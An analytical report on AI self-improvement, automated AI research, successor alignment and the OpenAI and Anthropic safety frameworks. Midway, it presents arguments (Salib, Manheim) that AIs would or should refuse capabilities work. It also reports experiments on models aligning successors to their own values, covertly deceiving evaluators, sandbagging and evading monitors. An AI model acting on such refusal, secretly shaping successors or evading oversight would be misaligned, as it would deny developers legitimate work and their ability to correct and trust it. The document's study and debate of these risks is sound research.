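AI works more autonomously in some of these phases than in others. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper by the developers of a fully open model, rates the autonomy of AI in eleven of their own research tasks. Experimentation and deployment reached level 4, where AI works independently towards goals that people set. Architecture design and learning algorithm design were at level 2, where people specify the procedure and handle the exceptions. The other seven tasks were in between. These ratings are the team's own impressions, but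 they fit the common view that engineering is easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

That view needs some qualification. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, a part of deciding what to pursue. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

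Counting automated tasks can also mislead, because the count doesn't show how those tasks are spread across projects. In ten projects like the one above, each with six tasks, AI could lead 50 per cent of the tasks in different ways. If it leads three tasks in every project, people take part in all ten. If it leads all six tasks in five of the projects, those five run from the first decision to the final memo without a person leading any step. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore recommends that companies report the level of automation for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every step.

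Epoch AI also cautions that its list describes how people do research, and that AI systems may make progress in quite different ways. For example, they might not need the memo if they have other ways of informing each other.

### What the slowest fifth does to the whole

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 80 of them tenfold. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, making it only 5 times faster.

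Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the time goes *s* times faster, then

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Under the formula, automating a wider range of tasks speeds up the project more than doing the same tasks faster. With a tenfold speed-up on 90 per cent of the work, the project takes 19 hours and goes 5.3 times faster, which is a larger gain than unlimited speed on 80 per cent of the work would give. Drexler likewise argues that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, while breaking all of them would bring a revolution.

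The law also limits the speedup that some forecasts imply. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* asked researchers about agents that could pass tests of implementing and debugging experiments. Some researchers' descriptions of their work suggested that such agents might automate half of their hours. Under the law, that would at most double the speed of the research.

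The example assumes that the steps follow one another, that the remaining 20 hours of work don't change, and that the project stays the same. None of these assumptions holds in real research. Researchers with time to spare could share out the remaining work and finish it sooner. But somebody has to check what the AI produces, and ten extra hours of checking would cut the speed-up from 3.6 to 2.6. The calculation also measures only how long a project takes. A team that runs ten times as many experiments will not necessarily learn ten times as much, since it probably tried its best ideas first.

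Scarce compute changes the result more than any of this. Suppose that 40 of the 80 hours are spent waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. Agents can't shorten that wait by writing code faster, so only the other 40 hours shrink, to 4. The project then takes 64 hours, an overall speed-up of about 1.6 times. Agents also run on chips, so using many of them may leave fewer chips for the experiments they are meant to speed up.

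Better methods can loosen this limit. If agents found a way to answer the same question with half the computing, the wait would fall to 20 hours and the project would take 44 hours, which is 2.3 times faster than at the start. As a precedent, Drexler describes later methods for choosing training settings that often need a tenth or less of the computing that a naive search through all the combinations would take. In the meantime, laboratories have to decide which experiments get the chips, and Ball points out that they do this through bureaucracy and internal politics, which seem much harder to automate than coding.

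### How automation spreads between companies

A company that sells access to its model also sells research labour to other developers. For instance, Zhang and colleagues ran their self-editing agent on a model from Anthropic. When Anthropic releases a better model, work like theirs can speed up the same day, even if the developers don't change their methods.

Open models spread further because anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, adapt them and run them without the original developer's permission. *ZGCM-1*, for example, was built with help from AI agents, and its fully open release gives other teams another model to build with.

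Methods also spread between companies. Hanson lists leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products among the factors that keep competitors close together. Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, and rivals can learn from published results which approaches are worth trying. In a 2018 talk, Effective Altruism's *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said he expected developers to "pounce on" each advance in learning techniques and use it in their own research.

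Two things slow the spread. First, companies often use a new model internally before they release it, and a company that gains a lot from automated research has a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer. A three-month delay leaves rivals further behind when progress is faster. Second, any number of companies can use the same method at once, but each chip can do only one company's work at a time, so a rival may learn exactly how a model was developed and still lack the chips to train one like it.

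### An ordinary extension of software tools?

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on these questions for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that the leading companies already used their best models to help build better ones, and most expected this use to grow. Participants also broadly agreed that an explosive acceleration was plausible enough to prepare for, and that better data on what was happening inside companies would be valuable.

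They disagreed about how likely an explosion was, and Toner and colleagues found that people often talked past each other because they had different processes in mind. Some expected AI to automate more and more of the research until no bottlenecks remained. Others thought automation might go just as far but yield too little scientific return to keep capabilities rising. A third group reasoned from Amdahl's law and expected tasks such as proposing whole research programmes to limit the overall speed-up. In the report's "expanding pie" model, people keep finding that progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make, so research may go very fast while people remain central to it.

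The most deflationary position is that AI is an ordinary extension of existing software tools. On this view, using AI for research is like moving from machine code to a modern programming language, or from paper to a spreadsheet. Those tools saved a great deal of labour, and people used the time to attempt harder things. Theano is a good example. One notable study gave this position some support by finding that AI tools slowed programmers down in some cases.

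The comparison is weaker as a forecast. Participants reported that each new generation of models took on tasks that had previously needed a person, whereas a new version of a spreadsheet does not replace the accountant's judgement. One participant at a leading AI company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone. The comparison will keep holding only if new work for people appears about as fast as AI takes over the old work. That may happen, but the history of programming languages doesn't show that it will.

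Evidence may not settle the dispute in time. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer. Rapid automation of coding is also ambiguous, because coding tasks are unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves up from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and setting strategy. But evidence about the highest level may arrive only shortly before full automation.

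### Whether the pieces end up in one system

Drexler's argument is open to the objection that if AI comes to do every research task, somebody could combine the pieces into one system that does all of the research, and that system would then be improving itself. This objection is more pressing now than in 2019, when Drexler wrote of many specialised services. Developers have since built general language models, and the same model may now write the code, monitor the training run and draft the memo.

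Drexler answers partly that anyone able to build a self-improving agent could more easily use the same technology to automate research directly, so powerful services would exist before the agent did. He also argues that a collection of narrow systems can be general as a whole even if no single component is, since coordinating tools is itself a task. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* grants that language models are now general in a more integrated way, but presents them as something people use to understand requests, direct tools and review results.

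Drexler disagrees, in a footnote, with those who think that today's spread of systems will almost inevitably collapse into a single autonomous agent. He writes that people are making strenuous and probably adequate efforts to prevent this, and that open, steerable arrangements offer equal practical value at lower risk. His argument depends on what developers will choose, and it would fail if one integrated system turned out to be cheaper or better at research than a collection of parts.

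Using one model in every role does not make the system a single agent. A company can give a thousand copies separate tasks, separate memories and limited permissions, and keep their weights fixed while they work. Drexler's distinction still applies in that case, but it offers less protection than he had in mind, because his design includes services that criticise and test one another, and a model that reviews the work of its own copy may miss the same errors.

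The distinction is harder to apply when the research produces the next version of the model that did the work. Ball's sequel, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, quotes OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's team had used early versions of the model to improve the training of later versions and to help deploy them. People were still in charge, so this was research automation and not yet successor-building, and Drexler could fairly call the early versions tools.

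## The view that a system which builds its successor is improving itself

The team behind GPT-5.3-Codex still chose what to try and judged the results. A third view of self-improvement holds that single-model self-improvement and the automation of AI research coincide once no person has to do that work. On this view, a model that can design and train its own successor is improving itself, even though its own weights do not change.

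### Definitions that count a successor as the self

The strict definition in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", reflects this view. It sets no minimum speed, so a system that took ten years to build each successor would still qualify. The article also describes future versions of Claude being improved by "Claude itself", which makes sense only if "Claude" means the whole series of models, because no single model in the series would get better.

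Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people set directions and judge results, or AI systems build their own successors. The company thinks it is probably heading into the second. Even in the third, people would oversee and verify the work of a "virtual lab" run by AI systems, so "fully autonomous" applies only to the design and development of the model.

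OpenAI's usage is less settled. Its June policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), applies the term to any AI development that AI accelerates, and reports early signs of it. In September OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI". It did not define "full", but the word suggests that RSI comes in degrees and that today's acceleration is near the low end. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the core challenge of automating AI research is to do it in a way that keeps people part of the improvement process. This hints that "full" could mean that the process no longer needs them. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic have much the same endpoint in mind, and OpenAI's goal for March 2028, an automated researcher working under human supervision, would fall short of it.

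The loose wording matters for policy because the blueprint calls for companies to track and report their progress towards RSI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup* objects that there is no agreed way to evaluate it.

### The Beijing red line

An older text treats self-improvement and successor-building as one danger. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed several red lines for AI in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The first is that an AI must not be able to "copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and assist. The next sentence expressly extends the rule to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

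It is also broader than Anthropic's definition in one respect. A model that trained another model of equal ability would cross the line, even though nothing had improved. The signatories seem to have been as worried about AI systems multiplying beyond human control as about their getting smarter.

The rule requires humans both to approve the work and to assist in it. On a literal reading, a laboratory would break the rule if managers signed off on every training run but AI systems did all the work. Today's research automation is permitted because people at OpenAI and Anthropic both approve the work and take part in it. But the statement sets no minimum for how much they must do, so a company could reduce the human share for years without clearly violating the rule.

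### The case for merging the pictures

Two laboratories could leave all their research to AI in different ways. In one, a model keeps training its own weights, while in the other, a model trains a new one from scratch and hands the research over to it. If the work goes equally well, after a year both laboratories will have a far more capable system that no person designed. A rival company or a government would have the same reasons for concern about either.

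The boundary between the two laboratories is also partly a matter of naming. A developer can train an existing model's weights further and call the result either an improved version or a new model. If an AI did the same with a copy of its own weights, it would be odd for the danger to depend on what it called the result.

The argument is stronger still for human control, which could weaken without any model editing itself. While people do part of the research, they have to understand some of it, and they may notice a strange result without looking for one. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", and large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them. If people no longer took part, that informal warning would be lost and control would depend entirely on deliberate checks. Anthropic fears that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models, where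 a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

This is a good argument about the endpoint, when an AI can produce its successor alone. It applies less well to the years before, when people are gradually leaving the work and a company might automate nearly all of its research without any AI having that ability.

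### Lermen's objection

Lermen thinks that using the same term for both processes hides differences in what would happen next. A system that understood itself as well as Yudkowsky imagined would very likely become far more capable in a short time, and it might keep its goals. Automated research might consist mostly of selecting data, tuning settings and improving training exercises, much as human researchers do now. It is less clear where that would lead, and each successor could drift further from the original goals.

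Lermen still agrees with the merged view about control, and expects both processes to end, by default, in people losing control and in "the end of the world". The two views differ on how fast this would happen and whose goals would prevail.

One reply is to keep the label for both processes and add an adjective. *Introspective* self-improvement would mean an AI observing and changing its own thinking, and *extrospective* self-improvement would mean AI systems doing the research that people do today. This would prevent some confusion and highlight a difference in oversight that the merged view omits. Outsiders have little opportunity to intervene when an AI changes its thinking while it runs, whereas research produces code, experimental records and a finished model that somebody can test before it replaces the old one.

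A more sceptical reply is that direct edits to a model have so far produced small gains compared with more computing and more experiments, so Lermen's narrower process may matter little in practice. Lermen does not argue that self-transparent systems will come before automated research has transformed the field.

Lermen's contrast also combines two separate questions, which system changes and whether the AI understands the change. The model in the Self-Rewriting experiment edited its own weights, but it had to test the edits to learn their effects, as an outside researcher would. An AI with a good theory of neural networks, on the other hand, could design a separate successor and know in advance what goals that successor would have. Most of Lermen's predictions about speed and goals seem to follow from the AI's understanding of the change, so they would also hold for a successor that the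 AI understood well.

### How goals could get lost

An AI that has goals and builds a more capable AI has to make the new system share those goals. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, calls this the successor alignment problem. The legal scholar Peter Salib worked through it before it had much practical relevance. His paper *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that made it for the same reasons that it threatens people.

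Suppose developers train an AI to make paper clips, using a formula, the objective function, that rewards it for each clip it produces. The AI wants to build a better clip-maker and to pass on its goal by copying the formula into the new system. Salib points out two problems with this plan. If the formula rewards each system only for its own clips, the new AI is a stronger competitor for metal. And even if both systems share a single count, the formula may not be what the first AI cares about. It earned rewards in training for bending metal into clips, so it may have come to value bending. The second AI might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The first AI would regard that as a disaster, even though the new system succeeds by the formula.

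Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. A system learns a goal that leads to the same behaviour as the intended one during training, but to different behaviour later. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open locked chests with keys. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key helped. When researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

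Salib's argument applies equally to an AI that retrains itself. The new version will have learned from new rewards and may have different goals from the old one. The AI could avoid this by identifying its real goals among its billions of weights and fixing them in place, but it would first have to work out how to interpret neural networks, which people have not done either. This supports Lermen's point about insight but weakens the contrast between self and successor, because an AI that edits itself without understanding its weights has no better guarantee of keeping its goals than one that trains a replacement.

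Buying faster hardware or running more copies of itself looks safer for an AI, because its weights would stay the same. Salib replies that an AI whose goal refers to itself ("maximise the metal that *I* bend") would create rivals by copying itself, and that a large group of copies may behave in ways none of them intended. Salib's argument seems weakest on faster hardware. Salib concedes that it carries relatively little risk, and answers mainly that it would be slow, limited and easy for people to notice.

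### Caution, covert influence or no effect

Salib expects an AI in this position to refrain from improving itself. The argument depends on the order in which AI acquires the abilities to recognize the risk, improve itself, and align the improved system. Recognizing the risk is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument and GPT-4 could already explain it. Alignment is probably the hardest, because few of the many ways to build a capable system give it the right goals. An AI would therefore understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress would level off at around the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

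Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, turns this into advice for future AI systems. Manheim stresses that today's models are building their replacements rather than improving themselves, and that companies discard each model as soon as they have a better one. A model that cared about its own survival would have little to gain from the work. A commenter on the piece recalls a tabletop exercise in which misaligned AIs declined to start an intelligence explosion because they doubted that they could control the result. This is weak evidence, because people devised the exercise and were presumably reasoning much as Salib does.

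The usual objection is that AIs would face the same competitive pressure as people. An AI might expect that if it refused, another company's AI would go ahead, and training for productive research might favour models that think their alignment methods are good enough. Salib thinks AIs could coordinate better than people, for example by showing one another their code. But a developer can retrain a model that refuses, as Manheim admits.

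A cautious AI might also have options other than refusing. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems could proceed in small steps, first building a successor only slightly more capable than themselves that they could still trust. Another commenter on Manheim's essay argues that improving oneself carefully may be much easier than building something new, because the AI can experiment on its own program and has access to the training method that produced it, which is likely to produce similar systems again. If that is right, an AI worried about its goals would favour modest changes to itself over wholly new successors. Progress would be somewhat slower, which could matter in a race.

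The second possibility is that the AI builds the successor but secretly gives it the AI's own goals. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, describes this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes it in a test question, where one option is to align the successor with the model's own values while making evaluators think it follows the official specification. The question measures whether a model would choose this option when offered it, which is very different from doing it unprompted.

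In a more detailed experiment, Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on short statements about what "I" refers to. Each version defined "I" as the model's weights, the running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The statements contained no wishes or intentions. They then asked each model to imagine that it had developed a more capable successor and was about to retire. It could make the successor its own continuation, place it under its own authority, or have it follow the operator, the party in charge of the system.

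The unmodified models chose the operator 96 per cent of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor their own continuation in 48, 44 and 43 per cent of cases. Versions that identified with their weights or the running process, which a new model cannot inherit, did so in about 10 per cent. So whether a model treats its successor as itself depends partly on what its developers have taught it about itself. A small amount of training could make the third view's central assumption true of a model, at least in its behaviour.

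These results do not show covert influence, because the models chose openly from a list in imagined situations. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. The unmodified models' deference to the operator in the first scenario offers limited reassurance, since it may depend on being given that option. When the options concerned only whether a successor would keep the model's present preferences, and did not include following the operator, these models chose to keep the preferences in about 98 per cent of cases.

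The third possibility, that the problem makes no difference, fits current practice best. Models can explain the risk and still help build their successors when asked, so understanding the argument isn't enough to make a model act on it. This doesn't refute Salib, whose argument concerns AIs that pursue their own goals and have some say in whether to build a successor. If later models have stronger and more lasting goals, covert influence seems more worrying than refusal, because a developer will notice a refusal but might not notice a slight bias in the training data.

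### When the distinction changes a prediction

A self-editing system that has insight into its own workings, or that changes only its scaffold, could improve faster than one that builds a successor, because it could make many changes without a long training run. Suppose each generation takes three months of research and three months of training. Even instant research would only halve the time, and any further speedup would have to come from more chips or more efficient training. Anthropic therefore expects compute and efficiency gains to determine the pace of progress once AI builds its own successors.

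Building a successor requires a training run, which outsiders might be able to detect. The Beijing statement recommends that governments register training runs above a certain size, and such a register could reveal that a company was training a successor. Anthropic warns, however, that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. If a model instead rewrote its scaffold or made small edits to its weights, the change might never appear in the register.

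Whether an AI's goals persist depends more on how it makes changes than on whether it modifies itself or builds a successor. An AI that knows how its goals are stored could preserve them in either case. One that relies on trial and error could lose them, so people would have to test the resulting system rather than infer its goals from those of the present one.

The distinction between improving oneself and building a successor makes little difference to whether people can correct a mistake once they have stopped following the research. It also doesn't help in judging how dangerous a finished system is, since a model that can break into computers can do so however it was built. When an AI improves its weights by ordinary training, the computing, the testing and the risk to its goals are much the same for both methods. The practical difference is that training a successor leaves the old version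 intact for people to go back to, while overwriting the model's own weights leaves nothing to restore unless somebody has kept a copy.

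## What the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks say

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a category for the danger of runaway AI progress, with tests that trigger safeguards. Most of the tests in OpenAI's category, "AI Self-improvement", concern how much AI adds to OpenAI's research as a whole, although the name suggests a single system changing itself. Anthropic's "Automated R&D in key domains" and Google DeepMind's "Machine Learning R&D" refer explicitly to research and development (R&D).

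### Which versions apply

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it would revise it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to two events. An unreleased OpenAI model being tested had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Astra model seemed to have reached critical hacking capabilities. The planned changes, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), concern monitoring, alignment and security during training. OpenAI did not propose a new definition of self-improvement.

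In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report dated 17 November, still used the category names and levels from April 2025. The 2025 wording on self-improvement therefore appears to still apply in December 2026.

Anthropic's policy changes faster. It went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July, and some of the small revisions changed what the threshold on AI research measures. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It had already revised the framework twice since May 2024, so a newer version may have replaced the levels described here.

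### How OpenAI got from autonomy to self-improvement

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a category called "Model Autonomy". A model reached the High level if it could carry out open-ended machine learning tasks in OpenAI's own codebase, which OpenAI regarded as a significant step towards self-improvement. It reached the Critical level if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with little instruction, steal its own weights, or conduct AI research fully autonomously.

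The first version of OpenAI's framework put two different dangers under one heading. A model that escapes and rents its own servers threatens human control even if it never improves anything, and a model could do excellent research without ever trying to leave the company's computers. The second version separates the two dangers and makes self-improvement one of three "Tracked Categories", alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds for each category and prepares safeguards in advance.

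The rest of the old category went into a lower tier, the "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Another is autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources. OpenAI also put deception in this tier, including "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a safety test than under real conditions, and "undermining safeguards", such as by colluding with the models that are supposed to oversee it.

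OpenAI gives two reasons for separating self-improvement from autonomy and replication. The evaluations differ, and self-improvement poses a different risk, namely "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". The second reason is about speed, so it would apply equally to one model rewriting itself and to ten thousand agents working alongside human researchers.

Each of OpenAI's Tracked Categories has to present a risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Self-improvement is an unusual category because it would lead to such harm indirectly, whereas the route from a biological weapons capability to harm is fairly direct. OpenAI fears that self-improvement could produce new capabilities and risks faster than its oversight could identify and deal with them, and that people could lose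 control of the system as a result. The eventual harm might come through hacking, biology or something nobody has thought of.

OpenAI's definition of the category allows for both single-model self-improvement and the automation of AI research, because it counts any acceleration of AI research by an AI system and gives improvements to that system's own abilities as one example. Neither threshold requires a system to improve itself.

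### High: an engineer for every researcher

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when its impact is equivalent to giving every researcher at the company a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The baseline is what those researchers could do in 2024. Without a fixed year, the baseline would rise as researchers got used to their tools, and each new model would have to add another engineer's worth of help beyond what last year's model provided.

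The test measures impact across the whole company, so it matters how useful the model is to people with many different projects. If OpenAI had 500 researchers, a model that made 50 of them vastly more productive and did nothing for the others would probably fall short, because the test is based on every researcher getting help. The imagined assistant is a mid-career engineer, who can build and debug an experiment and may suggest improvements, but the researcher still decides which question the experiment should answer.

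The test for High also doesn't require research to speed up by a stated amount. Five hundred extra engineers would add a great deal of labour, but if they all had to wait for the same chips, the next model might arrive only slightly sooner. High therefore measures added labour, in a unit a manager would recognise. It describes research automation with people in charge.

OpenAI cannot hire 500 engineers to make the comparison. It relies on automated evaluations that approximate a threshold, each with a score, fixed beforehand, that suggests the model may have reached it. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results along with other evidence and can ask for deeper studies, such as tests by outside experts. Company leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them. (OpenAI has placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High, the first model it has released to the public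 at that level, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports.)

These rules cover models that OpenAI plans to release and important agents that it uses only internally, if they represent a substantial advance in capability. Internal agents matter more for this category than for the others because an AI system can speed up OpenAI's research even if no customers have access to it.

OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because the same weights may perform better with a better scaffold. A system like AIDE², which rewrites scaffolds, would give OpenAI a reason to test again, but rewriting a scaffold would not by itself cross a threshold.

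At the High level, OpenAI requires less for self-improvement than for the other two categories. Its table of thresholds lists strong security controls for self-improvement, which protect the model from theft, but no safeguards against misuse or misalignment. For a biological or cybersecurity capability at the same level, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and for cybersecurity it needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

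OpenAI says the High threshold in this category is meant for preparation. Reaching it suggests that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and by then OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it would need at Critical. Under long-range autonomy, one of the Research Categories, OpenAI lists as a potential response that any model at High or Critical in any Tracked Category should have a report on safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI applies this, a model that reaches High for self-improvement needs such a report, even though the self-improvement row does not mention one.

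### Critical: a superhuman scientist or a fivefold pace

To reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, a model must be capable of "recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". The definition of recursive self-improvement is disputed. Lermen would not apply the term to a fully automated laboratory that trained new models from scratch, but OpenAI's definition would include one. OpenAI's usage is close to the view that a system which builds its successor is improving itself.

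OpenAI then offers two ways of establishing that a model has reached this point, and either is enough.

The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". It concerns what one agent can do, so OpenAI could in principle detect it in tests before the agent had sped anything up. It also requires more than the High threshold, which describes an engineer who assists a researcher, because a research scientist also forms hypotheses and decides which experiments are worth running.

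OpenAI's lagging indicator is a speed-up in AI progress that has already begun. The model must cause a "generational" improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace must be sustainable for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, sped up to four weeks, which implies that a step of that size took about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

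Several conditions in that sentence affect what would count:

- OpenAI measures *wall-clock time*, which is time on the calendar. If agents did a year's programming in a day but the training run still took four months, the new model would not arrive in four weeks.
- The progress must be equivalent. A company that released a model every four weeks, each with a fifth of the usual gain, would be moving at exactly its 2024 pace.
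- The speed has to last. At four weeks per generation, three months would bring about three generations, so a single quick success that used up all the easy ideas would not be enough.
- The model has to be the cause. If OpenAI went five times faster because it had bought many more chips, that would not show that the model was improving itself or anything else.

A fivefold speed-up is a demanding test. By Amdahl's law, if AI made some of the work ten times faster, that work would have to take up nearly 89 per cent of the original schedule for the whole to go five times faster. Since the schedule includes waiting for experiments and training runs, faster coding alone could not achieve this. AI would also have to find ways to learn as much from fewer or shorter runs.

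The two indicators don't quite match the phrase "fully automated AI R&D", because one is met by an exceptional agent and the other by an exceptional pace of progress. Either can be met without the other. Thousands of competent agents might bring about a fivefold pace while people still chose the projects, which would meet the lagging indicator even though the research was not fully automated and no agent was a superhuman scientist. OpenAI might also build a superhuman scientist but lack the chips to shorten the interval between models, which would meet the leading indicator with little or no acceleration.

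At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework had not yet specified them. The same instruction applies to the other two Tracked Categories. Development can therefore resume while the model still has the capability, once OpenAI has written an adequate standard and met it. Critical safeguards apply during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model.

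OpenAI's handling of Astra gives some idea of how it applies this rule in practice, though for a different danger. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In the preceding weeks, the company had kept many Astra workloads paused until they could move to more secure environments, while some training and evaluation that met the new requirements went ahead. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. These restrictions held up major work, but development as a whole continued. A similar halt for self-improvement would have to cover the use of the model for research, since that use is the source of the acceleration.

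The framework contains one exception, which applies to every category. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's.

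### OpenAI's second document

Another OpenAI policy also covers self-improvement, and it comes much closer to treating it as something a single system does. OpenAI published the policy on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, and the newer document applies relevant parts of it to the categories the laws use.

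OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has four categories of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and *loss of control*, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It has no category for AI research and places self-improvement under loss of control, listing both "self-improvement" and "autonomous self-improvement" as possible causes without explaining how they differ.

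Three tiers describe how far a model has got:

- At Tier 1 it can complete complicated tasks with several steps but is not close to a human expert. It deceives only in narrow situations where somebody has prompted it to.
- At Tier 2 it is broadly equivalent to a human expert on long, complicated tasks. It can evade many kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its written reasoning, and can hide flaws in software that survive expert review.
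- At Tier 3 it surpasses the best human experts on most complicated projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

None of the tiers mentions AI research, a human engineer as assistant or the time between two generations of models. The examples for Tier 3 include a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", but that resembles replication, which OpenAI had moved out of the self-improvement category a year earlier.

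The document's second and third tiers for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons largely reproduce the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework, in places word for word. OpenAI did not copy its self-improvement thresholds in the same way, and instead described one model's skill, independence and ability to deceive. This is most likely because the document follows the categories in the law, where the concern is a model that evades its developer or user.

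OpenAI can therefore classify the same events differently under its two policies. If honest, obedient models helped OpenAI produce a new generation every four weeks for half a year, they would meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement but would not fit Tier 3, which includes stealth. A model that was very good at long projects and at avoiding detection would fit Tier 3 even if OpenAI had never used it for research.

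The newer document also sets a much lower threshold for harm, covering a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, compared with thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It applies mainly to OpenAI's released models, and to internal use only in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", which implies that its approach to self-improvement is more settled. That approach is presumably in the Preparedness Framework, because the tiers contain no measure of self-improvement.

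### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, dealt with a model's ability to act and copy itself without human help, much like OpenAI's original autonomy category. Version 2.0, from October 2024, added a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by dramatically accelerating "effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with gains from better methods, so a method that halves the computing needed counts the same as doubling the computing available.

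Those alternatives are far apart, because a company might automate its most junior research jobs years before AI dramatically changed the overall pace. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), version 2.1, of March 2025, separated them into two levels, AI R&D-4 (the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work) and AI R&D-5 (the dramatic acceleration).

At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to develop an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. This requirement was sensible because a model that does the work of junior researchers has access to code, data and experiments, and so has opportunities to interfere with them. But the requirement made the assessment of whether a model could be trusted depend on whether it could replace a junior researcher, which turned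 out to be hard to determine.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it wanted. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had already promised, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. A model could therefore require a sabotage report without having crossed any threshold for research.

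### Anthropic's two routes

Two weeks after that judgement, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The threshold is now called "Automated R&D in key domains". These domains include AI research and other fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security. For AI research, Anthropic gives two specific ways the threshold can be crossed.

One route is that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. In version 2 the standard was an entry-level researcher. The present wording also covers the people who choose research directions and judge results, tasks that current models do much less well than running experiments. Anthropic would not have to dismiss anyone for the standard to be met, because AI only has to be capable of replacing the staff.

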